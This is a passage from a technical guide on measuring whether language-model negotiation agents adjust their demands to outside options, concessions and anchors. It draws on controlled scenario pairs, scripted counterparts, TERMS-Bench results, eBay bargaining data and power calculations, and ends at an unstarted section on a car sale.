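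A useful log therefore has to include both sides' offers, every acceptance and refusal, invalid attempts, the private values and alternatives each agent knew of, and when any of these changed. Even with all of this, one negotiation can't establish that an agent is rigid. Suppose two sellers each have a firm offer of $95,000 from another dealer, and both ask for $95,000 in every round. The first is matching the offer, while the second would ask for $95,000 whatever its alternatives were. Only the second is rigid, but their records are identical. Measuring a response slope would require observing a seller's demands under at least two values of the rival offer.

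Some facts, notably the time left and the buyer's offers, change within a single negotiation, but they tend to change together. Suppose the buyer raises its bid by $4,400 a round while the seller lowers its price by the same amount. The seller may be matching the buyer's concessions, or it may be following the steady schedule from the first table, which does not depend on the buyer. To tell which, someone has to hold the buyer's bid fixed and see whether the seller keeps lowering its price.

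## Testing by changing one fact at a time

A controlled test compares a seller's demands in two negotiations that are identical except for one fact. If the demands differ by more than chance would explain, that fact caused the difference. Logs from ordinary use rarely contain such a pair, so a tester has to write one.

### Two scenarios and one difference

To find out whether the seller agent responds to its disagreement payoff, a tester can proceed as follows:

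1. Choose one fact and two values for it. Here the machine is worth $60,000 to the seller in one scenario and $70,000 in the other.
2. Write two sets of instructions in which only that number differs. The description of the machine, the order of the sentences and the number of rounds stay the same.
3. Fix the buyer's behaviour in advance, including its wording.
4. Run each scenario many times, because a language model that samples its replies can quote different prices in the same situation.
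5. Calculate the response slope from the average demands in the two scenarios, and compare it with the predicted slope.

If the seller asks for an average of $88,000 in the first scenario and $92,600 in the second, both in round 4, its response slope is 0.46, close to the one half that Nash's solution predicts.

The prediction has to match the buyer in the test. Nash's solution assumes a buyer who bargains as well as the seller does, but a scripted buyer only follows its rule. Suppose the seller can make a single offer and knows that the buyer's chance of accepting falls linearly from 100% at $70,000 to zero at $100,000. The seller's expected gain is then proportional to (p − v) × (100 − p), where p is the ask and v is the machine's value to the seller, both in thousands of dollars. This is the same product as in Nash's solution, so the best ask is again $80,000 or $85,000 and the predicted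 slope is one half. If the seller instead knows that the buyer will accept anything up to $100,000, the best ask is $100,000 whatever the machine is worth to the seller. The predicted slope is then zero, so the test cannot detect rigidity.

A third scenario, used as a control, keeps the machine's value at $60,000 but changes an irrelevant number, such as a stock number, from 60 to 70. If the agent's demands rise here too, it is reacting to larger numbers in its instructions rather than to its bargaining position.

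### Replaying the opening

Small differences grow during a full negotiation. A slightly higher opening ask can draw a different bid from the buyer, and by round 5 the two scenarios may have quite different histories. This happens even with a scripted buyer if the script reacts to the seller. TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, tested 13 models against a scripted buyer. On a price scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the buyer's average bids across models was 0.8 in round 2 and 3.4 by round 4.

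A tester can avoid this by replaying a recorded opening. Suppose the seller asked for $98,000, the buyer bid $66,000, the seller came down to $94,000 and the buyer went up to $70,000. The tester gives the agent this transcript in both scenarios, changes only the machine's value in the agent's private instructions, and asks for the next move. Repeating this 50 times per scenario produces 100 moves that all follow the same history.

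The same method can find the lowest price the agent will accept. The tester replaces the buyer's last bid with $72,000, $76,000, $80,000 and $84,000 in turn, and records how often the agent accepts each. If it usually accepts $80,000 when the machine is worth $60,000 but accepts nothing below $84,000 when the machine is worth $70,000, its demand has risen even if its asking prices haven't. Both scenarios need the same bids, because the agent can also infer something about the buyer's limit from a bid.

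In a replay, the agent inherits asks it might not have made. With a machine worth $70,000 it might have opened higher, and it may now stay near $94,000 to be consistent with its earlier offers. That would make its response to the new value look weaker than it is, so some replays should start before the seller's first ask. The tester also has to delete any private reasoning in the transcript that mentions the old value, or the agent will read two contradictory figures. Since a replay stops after one move, only full negotiations can show where the price ends up.

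### Why the buyer should follow a script

Using a second language model as the buyer makes the results hard to interpret, because the division of the surplus depends on which models are negotiating. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When models from different providers met, swapping which provider's model was the seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. On the $40,000 surplus in the machine sale, that would be $2,800 to $7,200, similar in size to the $5,000 response the tester is looking for.

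A constant bias would cancel out if the same model played the buyer in both scenarios. But a language model buyer also reacts to what the seller writes. A seller with a more valuable machine may argue harder, and the buyer may then give in sooner, which raises the price even though the seller's series of asks is the same.

In Liang and Xu's results on patience, the discount factors written into the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in surplus division that their design explained. The models clearly responded to these factors, but both sides could read them, so we can't tell from the final division whether the seller asked for more, the buyer conceded more, or both.

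To rank models in PieArena, Zhu and colleagues estimate each model's skill together with the advantages of speaking first and of playing each role. This statistical correction makes the rankings fairer, but the skill scores don't measure how much a model's demands change when its bargaining situation changes.

A scripted counterpart follows a known rule, so a tester can repeat its part exactly or calculate what it would have done. However, a script is less realistic than a human counterpart. Zhang and colleagues based their script on bargaining research but did not estimate it from the behaviour of real negotiators, and an agent that responds well to a script might respond differently to a person.

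### The design of TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues released TERMS-Bench in May 2026. The tested model plays either the buyer or the seller against a scripted counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden type with three parts: a reservation price, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round, the counterpart accepts, leaves or makes another offer. It never accepts a price beyond its reservation price. It can leave only from the halfway point on, and only if the model's current offer is beyond its reservation price.

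With each new offer, the counterpart closes part of the gap between its last offer and its reservation price. A neutral buyer of medium urgency closes 26 percent of the gap per round. If its reservation price is $100,000 and it last bid $70,000, its next two bids are $77,800 and $83,600, apart from random noise. The buyer also concedes less to a seller that concedes quickly. If the seller has been coming down by a tenth of the price range each round, the buyer closes only 21 percent of the gap, or less in the more reactive versions of the script.

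The script comes in six versions, which Zhang and colleagues call families. They differ in how strongly the counterpart reacts to the model's recent offers and in what its wording gives away:

| Family | Reaction to the model's offers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weaker | Reflects the true stance |
| Taciturn | Weaker | Noncommittal |
| Expressive | Stronger | Reflects the true stance |
| Strategic | Stronger | Noncommittal |
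| Stochastic | Moderate, with noisy prices | Weak and noisy clues |
| Adversarial | Strongest, and 80 percent of counterparts are aggressive | Pressuring |

Each of the 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each family in each of three situations. In the first, a deal was possible. In the second, a deal was possible and the counterpart was more urgent. In the third, no price suited both sides. Random seeds fixed the private values in advance, so every model faced the same 1,800 cases. The seeds also matched cases across situations, so an ordinary negotiation and its urgent version have the same reservation prices and stance and differ only in the counterpart's urgency.

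For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran three simple programs that give up 1, 10 or 30 percent of the remaining distance to their own reservation price with each offer. Nothing the counterpart offers or says affects the size of these concessions, so a working test must flag the programs as rigid towards the other side.

Not all of the programs ignore what the machine is worth to them. Suppose each program sells the machine and opens at $100,000. After nine concessions, the 1 percent program asks for $96,500 if the machine is worth $60,000 to it and $97,400 if it is worth $70,000. Its slope is about 0.09, meaning that its demand rises by about 9 cents for each extra dollar of value. The 30 percent program asks for $61,600 and $71,200, a slope of 0.96. A sound test of the response to disagreement payoffs should flag the 1 percent program as nearly rigid but not the 30 percent program.

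### High deal rates and unequal shares

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95 percent of possible deals. Their shares of the surplus, with a failed negotiation counted as zero, varied much more. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 percent of possible deals and took 52 percent of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 percent and took 69 percent. GPT-4o-mini, the older model, closed only 52 percent and took 19 percent.

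The 1 percent program closed 92 percent of possible deals and took 27 percent of the surplus, doing better than GPT-4o-mini on both measures. Almost all its deals came from accepting the counterpart's offer, since the counterpart accepted the program's price in only about 0.1 percent of negotiations. A high deal rate is therefore not evidence against rigidity, because an agent that barely lowers its price can close nearly as many deals as the strongest models if the other side keeps conceding and the agent is willing to accept.

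A rise in an agent's share of the surplus doesn't prove that the agent responded to the changed fact, because urgent counterparts concede faster and accept more readily whatever the agent does. When the counterpart became more urgent, Claude Opus 4.7's average share across the six families rose by 3.2 points, from 64.4 to 67.6 percent, but the 1 percent program's share rose by 3.4 points. The other two programs gained about one point each. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6.8 points, so some of its gain probably came from its own offers, but confirming this would require comparing the offers.

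TERMS-Bench has a more basic limit as a test of bargaining position, because its main set of negotiations fixes both sides' outside options at zero. Reservation prices vary from case to case, but no agent ever has a rival offer. The results therefore can't show how an agent's demands change when its outside option gets better or worse. A tester could measure this by keeping the script and seeds the same and adding a rival offer that the agent can leave to accept.

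### Failing to infer and failing to act

A seller may ask the same price of a rich buyer and a poor one because it can't tell them apart, or because it can but doesn't adjust its price. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these failures by giving models the information they would otherwise have to work out.

In one condition, the model received the correct beliefs about its counterpart in every round. Because the script is known, software could apply Bayes' rule to the talks so far to calculate the likely range of the counterpart's reservation price, its probable urgency and the chance of each stance. In another condition, the model received the counterpart's true type. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an approximately optimal strategy against the script as a reference.

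The gain from correct beliefs shows how much poor inference was costing the model. The further gain from knowing the true type shows the cost of the uncertainty that remains even after perfect inference. Any distance still left to the reference comes from failing to use what the model knows. As percentages of the total gap between each model's usual result and the reference, the three parts were:

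| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

A negative figure for failure to act means the model outperformed the reference when given the true type, which is possible because the reference is only approximate. GPT-4o-mini's −6 means correct beliefs made its results slightly worse.

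A related experiment put the counterpart's type in the prompt and switched off the counterpart's messages. GPT-5's share of the surplus rose from 56 to 97 percent. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 20 to 18 percent, although it could state the counterpart's type almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour did change, which suggests it was not rigid, despite the small change in its share. It closed slightly more deals than before and took less from each.

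The same comparison works for the machine sale. The buyer's limit is $100,000 in one scenario and $110,000 in the other. The tester first lets the seller infer the limit from the buyer's bids, then runs both scenarios again with the limit stated. If the seller demands about $5,000 more in the $110,000 scenario only when the limit is stated, its weakness is in inferring the limit. If it doesn't demand more even then, it is failing to act on a fact it has been given.

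### How many runs

Suppose the machine's value rises by $10,000, the predicted change in price is $5,000, and prices in repeated runs of the same scenario have a standard deviation of $4,000. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. In thousands of dollars, the number of runs needed in each scenario is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 5² ≈ 10.05

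The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two standards. Rounding up gives 11 runs per scenario. Zhu and colleagues ran six negotiations for each ordered pair of models in each scenario, which would be too few for this test but is enough for a ranking that pools many pairs.

Eleven runs per scenario can be enough to show that an agent responds to a changed fact, but they are too few to show that it doesn't. Suppose the average price rises by $2,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$1,600 to $5,600. The rise is not statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to call the agent rigid, because the interval includes both zero and the full predicted response.

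An equivalence test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The tester decides in advance how large a response must be to matter, and concludes that the agent is rigid only if the data rule out a response above that bound. A bound of $1,250 is a quarter of the predicted change and corresponds to a slope of one eighth. Anbarci and Feltovich's human subjects would imply a muted response of about $2,500, twice the bound, so an agent that bargains as people do should not fall within it.

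In practice, the tester calculates a 90 percent confidence interval and checks that all of it lies between −$1,250 and $1,250. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the true response is zero, each scenario needs

2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 4² / 1.25² ≈ 175.2

or 176 runs. An observed rise of $300 would then have an interval from about −$400 to $1,000, and the agent would count as rigid. If the true response were $500 instead of zero, the test would need about twice as many runs to have the same chance of success.

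The number of runs depends heavily on how much prices vary:

| Question | Runs per scenario, standard deviation $4,000 | Runs per scenario, standard deviation $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a response, if the true one is $5,000? | 11 | 41 |
| Is there a response, if the true one is $2,500? | 41 | 161 |
| Is the response within $2,500 of zero? | 44 | 176 |
| Is the response within $1,250 of zero? | 176 | 702 |

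A larger change in the fact reduces the number of runs needed. If the machine's value rises by $20,000, a slope of one eighth corresponds to $2,500 instead of $1,250, and 44 runs are enough. But the new value must stay well below the buyer's limit, or there will be little left to bargain over.

Runs also have to be independent. Zhang and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely reply every time and ran each case once, so the variation in their results came from the different cases. Repeating one case 176 times at that setting would produce nearly the same transcript each time, and so provide little more information than a single run. To avoid this, a tester can let the model sample its replies, or vary incidental details such as names and the type of machine. Using the same details in both scenarios also lets the tester compare prices in pairs. If paired prices have a correlation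 of 0.75, 44 pairs estimate the price difference as precisely as 176 unpaired runs per scenario.

### How the test can mislead

An agent whose demands don't change may have overlooked the machine's value, especially if its instructions are long. The simplest check is to copy the conversation after the agent's move and ask the agent in the copy what the machine is worth if the talks fail. Asking in the original conversation could draw the agent's attention to the figure and change its next offer.

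A behavioural check is to raise the machine's value to $105,000, more than the buyer will pay. A seller that still agrees to $95,000 has either missed the figure or ignored it. Zhu and colleagues screened 326 candidate models for PieArena in a similar way, keeping only those that reliably walked away when no deal could benefit both sides and that respected their BATNA in another exercise. Among the models in TERMS-Bench, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when none should have been possible, and it did so in about one case in 600.

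Passing such a check shows only that the selling agent read the machine's value and won't accept less. It could still ask for $95,000 whatever that value is.

Sometimes two facts change together. In TERMS-Bench, the two reservation prices lie at equal distances from a midpoint, so widening the bargaining range by $10,000 lowers the seller's value by $5,000 and raises the buyer's limit by $5,000. If the surplus is divided equally, these changes cancel out, and an agent should demand the same price in narrow and wide ranges. In a commercial version of the benchmark, walking away costs 5 percent of the expected surplus in ordinary negotiations and 10 percent when the counterpart is urgent, so comparing the two changes both urgency and the outside option. Shah and colleagues' house negotiations also combined several changes.

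The buyer's wording can change unnoticed along with the fact being tested. If a language model writes new messages for the scripted buyer in each run, they may differ systematically between the scenarios, and that could affect the result. When Zhang and colleagues removed the counterpart's messages but kept its pricing rule, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about 4 percentage points more of the surplus in the deals they closed, which would be $1,600 in the machine sale.

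Tests based on final prices need more runs and give biased results when a model rarely closes deals. This is especially a problem in timed talks, where some models almost never reach agreement. At GPT-4o-mini's closing rate of 52 percent, collecting 176 prices takes about 340 runs. The closed deals are also a biased sample. Suppose a seller's asks are spread evenly from $74,000 to $86,000 in one scenario and from $79,000 to $91,000 in the other, so the true response is $5,000. If the buyer accepts nothing above $80,000, the closed deals average $77,000 and $79,500. The measured response is then $2,500, half the true one, and only one run in twelve closes in the second scenario. Comparing the asks in a set round, including those from failed talks, avoids this bias.

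The rules of the talks, or the software that runs them, can also determine the offers. If a protocol requires the seller to come down by at least $2,000 a round, a seller that opens at $98,000 can ask for no more than $80,000 in round 10, however much the machine is worth to it. TERMS-Bench replaces any ask above the top of the price range with the top price, so a seller that tried to raise its ask from $110,000 to $120,000 under a cap of $100,000 would appear not to have moved. If the software can't read a seller's reply and there is no acceptable bid to take, it offers the seller's reservation price instead. That offer changes dollar for dollar with the reservation price, a slope of exactly one, even though the agent didn't choose it. A tester should exclude these substituted offers and introduce the changed fact before the first ask, while the seller is still free to choose any price.

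## Whether the agent answers the other side's concessions

The buyer's bids can change in every round, so a seller agent has more chances to respond to them than to any other part of its bargaining situation. To see whether it does, a tester can play it against two scripted buyers that both open at $66,000 and have a limit of $100,000. One concedes steadily, raising its bid by $3,000 a round, while the other barely moves, adding only $200. Each accepts any ask at or below its own next bid. Because the buyers share a limit and an opening bid, neither the width of the bargaining range nor anchoring on the first bid can explain a difference in the seller's asks.

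After five rounds the steady buyer has reached $78,000 and the stiff buyer $66,800, a difference of $11,200. The tester compares the seller's average ask in round 6 and divides the difference by $11,200. Three sellers might produce these results, in thousands of dollars:

| Seller | Ask to the steady buyer | Ask to the stiff buyer | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late conceder that follows only the clock | 87.7 | 87.7 | 0 |
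| Seller that matches the buyer's concessions | 86 | 95 | −0.80 |
| Seller that exploits a soft buyer | 94 | 88 | 0.54 |

Matching and exploiting are both responses, although their slopes have opposite signs, so a tester who counted only matching would wrongly call a good exploiter rigid. Exploiting earns the most if the buyers never change pace and waiting costs nothing. The seller should then hold out for the $93,000 that the steady buyer will reach in round 10, and expect no more than $67,800 from the stiff one. The late conceder sells to the steady buyer in round 7 for $82,200, so ignoring the bids costs it $10,800. Matching makes more sense against a buyer that might stop conceding if it gets nothing in return.

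The seller may also be inferring the buyer's limit from the bids. If it still responds to them when its instructions state the $100,000 limit, it is responding to how fast the buyer concedes.

### Conceders, competitors, matchers and inverters

In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) tested 13 negotiating programs in this way, seven of them from a 2010 competition, using a soft opponent and a hard one. The soft opponent lowered its demands at a steady rate over three minutes. The hard one repeated its favourite deal until time ran out. Most of the talks covered several issues, such as the price and delivery time of bicycle parts.

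For each program they calculated a concession rate, based on the lowest demand it made during the talks. In the machine sale, with prices running from $100,000 down to $60,000, the rate would be

concession rate = (100 − lowest ask) / (100 − 60)

A rate of 0 means the seller never moved, and a rate of 1 means it offered the buyer the best price in the range. Comparing the rates against the two opponents gives four classes:

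| Class | Against a soft opponent | Against a hard opponent | Example | Measured rates (soft, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Concedes | Holds | Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42, 0.01 |
| Inverter | Holds | Concedes | Yushu | 0.11, 0.95 |
| Conceder | Concedes | Concedes | Agent Smith | 0.46, 1.00 |
| Competitor | Holds | Holds | IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.05, 0.05 |

A conceder can be as unresponsive as a competitor. One program in the study made offers at random, and its two rates were 0.97 and 1.00. Rigidity depends on the difference between the rates, not on how high they are.

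Even a large difference can be misleading. The Boulware program scored 0.14 against the soft opponent and 1.00 against the hard one, so Baarslag and colleagues classed it as an inverter. But the program calculates every offer from the time elapsed, so the gap must come from the length of the talks. A soft opponent soon offers a price the program will accept, which ends the talks before the program makes its large late concessions. A hard opponent keeps the talks going until the deadline, so the program does make those concessions.

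The same thing happens to the late conceder in the machine sale. Its lowest ask is $82,200 against the steady buyer and $68,400 against the stiff one, which gives rates of 0.44 and 0.79. Yet it asked both buyers for the same price in every round that both negotiations reached. Comparing asks in the same round, as in the first table, avoids the error. The same error may explain the scores of Yushu, which also concedes mainly as the deadline approaches. It can't explain those of Simple Nice Tit for Tat, which conceded less in longer negotiations.

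The four best programs in the 2010 competition all conceded little to the soft opponent, with concession rates between 0.02 and 0.20. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that a successful agent exploits soft opponents, and that tit for tat does worse because it does not exploit them. Their own tit-for-tat agent nonetheless reached the finals the following year, as they report in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*.

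Deal rates also vary with the opponent, even when the agent's rule stays the same. In the freight negotiations of Nguyen and colleagues, a broker set its offers with a formula that ignored the trucking firm's bids. It closed every deal with a scripted firm that conceded steadily, but only 4.4 percent with one that barely conceded.

The same experiments suggest that a language model instructed to be tough is no substitute for an unyielding scripted agent. When Nguyen and colleagues had a model instead of a script play the unyielding firm, the firm's agreement rate with the same broker rose from 4.4 to 52.9 percent.

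### How people respond on eBay

The largest body of evidence on how people respond to concessions comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer propose less than the listed price and gives each side up to three offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings and found that concessions were gradual and reciprocal. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, explain that when one party concedes more, the other on average does too, a pattern that is hard to produce with standard models.

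The eBay researchers measured a concession as a share of the gap between the last two offers. If a seller asks $98,000, the buyer bids $66,000 and the seller comes down to $90,000, the seller has conceded $8,000 of a $32,000 gap, or one quarter. This measure can hide a seller's response to the buyer's bid. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found that people often offer the midpoint between the last two offers in seven settings, including used-car sales, housing and trade tariffs. A seller that always offers the midpoint concedes half the gap, whatever the buyer bids. But starting from $98,000, it asks for $82,000 after a bid of $66,000 and $84,000 after a bid of $70,000. Its ask rises by half of any increase in the bid, a slope of one half, so it is not rigid.

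People who make counteroffers rarely repeat their earlier price. In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2022) examined 6.7 million eBay negotiations in which the seller answered the buyer's first offer with a price. The seller repeated the asking price in 1.3 percent of them. That figure leaves out sellers who declined without naming a price, so it understates how often sellers refuse to move. Sellers who had insisted on their price with earlier buyers were more likely to do so again.

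Repetition was most common when the buyer's first offer was either close to zero or close to the asking price. Send and Serena suggest that a very low offer may hurt the seller's pride, while a generous one may encourage the seller to push for more. They also describe sellers that Green and Plunkett trained on the eBay data with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes. These sellers reacted harshly to generous offers, which signal that the buyer will pay more, and sold more items at higher prices than the human sellers did.

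Given the U-shaped pattern, a seller that holds its price against both a very stiff and a very generous buyer might still concede to one in between. A third scripted buyer, adding perhaps $1,500 a round, would show whether it does.

The eBay data can serve as a baseline for whether an agent's concessions should rise or fall with the other side's, but not for how much. Buyers there choose their own bids, and a low bid may mean that the item is overpriced. A seller who then refuses to lower the price may be reacting to something about the item that also affected the bid, rather than to the bid itself.

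### A tournament of asking and refusing

A recent tournament seems to suggest that agents hardly respond to each other. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had fifteen agents play 1,049 games. In each game, one agent, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, though it could give money away if that seemed reasonable. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a person or group in need, and could use emotional appeals and arguments but not threats or deception. Each agent had up to ten turns, and every agent met every other in both roles.

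This design shows how much of the variance, or spread, in the amount of money transferred is explained by the holder's identity and how much by the requester's. The holder's identity explains a large share if some holders lose much more than others regardless of who is asking, and the same reasoning applies to how much requesters collect. Across the fifteen agents, the average share given away ranged from 0 to 83.5 percent, while the average share collected ranged only from 9.1 to 31.9 percent. The holder's identity explained 47 percent of the variance and the requester's 2 percent.

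A few extreme agents accounted for much of the gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models that Sadab and colleagues had trained to persuade were unusually generous as holders. Excluding these five holders, and the two trained models as requesters, narrowed the gap to 22 percent versus 4 percent.

Holders that refused the first request more often tended to lose less overall. First-turn refusal rates ranged from 27 to 100 percent, and their rank correlation with total losses was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Part of this correlation arises because a gift on the first turn also counts as a loss. But when Sadab and colleagues measured refusals in half of each agent's games and losses in the other half, the correlation was −0.75.

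Holders could also keep the money by giving small amounts instead of refusing outright. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest refusal rate, 27 percent, but its first gifts averaged under $5 and it lost only 11 percent overall. The size of the first gift was a good predictor of later giving. Holders that began with $5 or less eventually gave everything in 4 percent of games, compared with 80 percent for those that began with $25 to $50.

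Training could move this behaviour in either direction. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader, so it saw almost no examples of refusing. When it played the holder, it gave away 12 percent of its money before this training and 84 percent afterwards. The chance that it gave something on the first turn rose from 14 to 71 percent. The researchers did not train a comparison model on similar conversations that included refusals, so the lack of refusals is a plausible but unproven cause.

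They then trained a smaller model, with about 4 billion parameters, on 842 replies from two Grok models in games where the requester got nothing. The small model gave away 95 percent of its money before training and 1 percent afterwards, when it kept the full $100 in 98 percent of episodes. Training the same small model to ask for money helped it against other holders, but it collected only 2 percent from the version trained to refuse.

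### Does a small requester share mean unresponsive holders?

The variance split looks like a ready-made measure of unresponsiveness. A holder that gives everyone the same amount takes no notice of who is asking, so a group of such holders would leave the requesters with almost no share of the variance. But a small requester share can also arise when holders do respond. Consider two holders and two requesters:

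| | Requester 1 | Requester 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder A gives | $0 | $0 |
| Holder B gives | $60 | $100 |

Holder B responds strongly to who is asking, giving one requester $40 more than the other. Yet the holder's identity explains 89 percent of the variance, because the two holders differ so much from each other. The requester's identity explains less than 6 percent, and the particular pairing explains the rest. If both holders gave everyone $10, both would be unresponsive, but there would be no variance to explain.

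A more direct measure is how much each holder's gifts vary across requesters. Sadab and colleagues report results by pairing, and nearly every entry is zero for the three holders that gave almost nothing. Those holders were unresponsive in this game, but we can infer little about the other twelve from the 47 percent figure. Differences between repeated games played by the same two agents accounted for 48 percent of the variance. Those differences may come partly from randomness in the models' replies and partly from responses to what the requester wrote in a particular game.

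The requesters' messages may also have been too alike to show whether holders respond to them. Sadab and colleagues classified 36 percent of the messages as thanks or rapport-building and less than 1 percent as explicit logical argument. To vary the messages, the researchers had requesters plead for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in the other half. The wording changed a good deal, but holders gave 19.8 percent for the individual and 22.0 percent for the group, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This is good evidence about one kind of appeal, but it leaves open what holders would do if the requester could show evidence or make a binding promise.

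No requester in the tournament could make a concession either, so the tournament can't show whether an agent responds to concessions. A buyer that raises its bid in the machine sale changes what the seller can earn, but a requester's moving story doesn't change the holder's payoff.

The instructions gave holders another reason not to respond, because they told every holder to put keeping the money first. Some of the differences between holders may therefore reflect how strictly each model follows instructions. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run the game with a neutral prompt.

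Most importantly, the holder gained nothing by giving. Its best play was to refuse every request, so the predicted slope was zero and constant refusal was not a sign of rigidity. The student that kept all its money would have produced the same results whether it had learned to refuse only when giving gains nothing or to refuse in every situation.

### Making refusal costly

Changing the game slightly could distinguish between these possibilities. In one version, the requester returns $2 for every $1 it receives, and the holder knows this. In the other, the requester returns nothing. A holder that wants as much money as possible should give everything in the first version and nothing in the second. If the student trained on refusals kept its $100 in both, it would be rigid.

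In ordinary price bargaining, too, refusing a good price forfeits the gain from a sale. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models play 15,000 negotiations in which both sides earned nothing without a deal. In two thirds of them, some price would have benefited both sides. The best model, when selling, opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach a deal. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. If it had held its opening price, it would have lost many of those deals.

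The results don't show whether the models responded to the other side's concessions. The models' instructions recommended ambitious openings and smaller concessions as the talks went on, so a model could produce that pattern just by following them. Bergemann and colleagues also measured what share of the remaining distance to its limit an agent conceded in each round, but only in valid deals, so the average would leave out an agent that never moved and never closed a deal.

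A test with the two scripted buyers avoids both gaps if the tester leaves out advice on conceding and counts the failed talks. A seller that insists on $95,000 for all ten rounds sells to neither buyer. It gives up a gain of $33,000 with the steady buyer, whose offers would have reached $93,000, and $7,800 with the stiff one.

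## Whether first offers outweigh real values

A seller can respond sensibly to most of the buyer's bids and still give too much weight to the first number in the talks. Anchoring occurs when an early number influences later offers more than the information it carries justifies. Some agents stay too close to their own opening offer, so a seller that starts at $95,000 finishes higher than if it had started at $85,000. Others move towards whichever number came first, even if the other side named it. The first kind looks stubborn and the second looks accommodating, but both give too little weight to the machine's value to the seller.

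A high opening isn't a sign of either fault. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the strong models scaled their openings and concessions to the item's value, and took a similar share of the surplus whether the item cost $20 or $2,000. Their openings would correlate closely with their final prices because both follow the item's value, so measuring anchoring requires changing the opening while keeping the value the same.

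### Varying the opening and the value separately

Suppose the tester gives the seller agent a transcript containing its opening ask and the buyer's refusal. The tester flips a coin to set that ask at $85,000 or $95,000, and flips again to choose whether the agent's private instructions say the machine is worth $60,000 or $70,000 to it if the talks fail. As in the earlier single-offer example, the agent then names one final price, knowing how the buyer's chance of accepting falls as the price rises. Its best price is again $80,000 at the lower value and $85,000 at the higher. The opening ask should not affect the final price, because it doesn't change the buyer's chance of accepting.

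Invented results for an anchored seller might look like this, in thousands of dollars:

| Machine's value to the seller | Opened at 85 | Opened at 95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| 70 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 82.5 |

Raising the opening offer by 10 raises the final price by 4, when the predicted increase is zero. Raising the machine's value by 10 raises the average price by only 0.5, when the predicted increase is 5.

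If the agent had chosen its own openings, this fault might have gone unnoticed. A seller might well open at $85,000 when the machine is worth $60,000 and at $95,000 when it is worth $70,000. The price would then rise from $80,000 to $84,500, a slope of 0.45, which would look almost perfect. Such an agent responds to the machine's value almost entirely through its choice of opening, so if the value changes later in the talks, the agent's price will hardly move.

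Profits would not reveal the fault either, because the anchored seller's expected profit, averaged over the four cells, is about $300 (3 percent) below the best possible $10,400.

Testing both factors together requires no extra runs. With 88 runs in each cell, the tester has 176 at each value and 176 at each opening, which matches the larger equivalence test described earlier.

So far the seller has always spoken first, so the results can't distinguish clinging to its own number from following the first number. To separate them, the tester can let the buyer open with a randomly chosen bid and then insert the seller's randomly chosen ask. The two kinds of agent would produce different slopes:

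| Agent | Slope on its own ask, seller speaks first | Slope on its own ask, buyer speaks first | Slope on the buyer's bid, buyer speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clings to its own opening | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Follows the first number | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

### When a first offer carries information

Some response to the other side's first offer is rational, because the offer can reveal that side's limit. Suppose buyers who can pay $100,000 usually open at $66,000, while those who can pay $110,000 usually open at $72,000. A seller that hears $72,000 instead of $66,000 should expect the higher limit and raise its target from $80,000 to $85,000. The target then rises by $5,000 for a $6,000 increase in the opening bid, a slope of about 0.83 without any anchoring.

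The tester can remove this justification by choosing the scripted buyer's opening bid at random, regardless of the buyer's limit. The tester should also tell the agent that the bid is random, because otherwise it may reasonably assume that a high bid comes from a rich buyer. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues randomise how harsh the scripted counterpart's first offer is, so that the offer doesn't reveal the counterpart's reservation price. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) notes that people tend to cling to an anchor even when it is a completely arbitrary number.

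Private information can make a first offer look like a stronger anchor than it is, as in Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations. When the buyer opened, the first quantity proposed had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity. But buyers with high demand opened at about 78 units on average and buyers with low demand at about 42, so the opening mostly reflected what the buyer needed. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.35.

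The correlation for payments held up better, at 0.63 to 0.69 within each group. It still doesn't isolate anchoring, because each group combines nine models and four patience settings, and either could affect both the first and last payments.

### A car sale with ten terms

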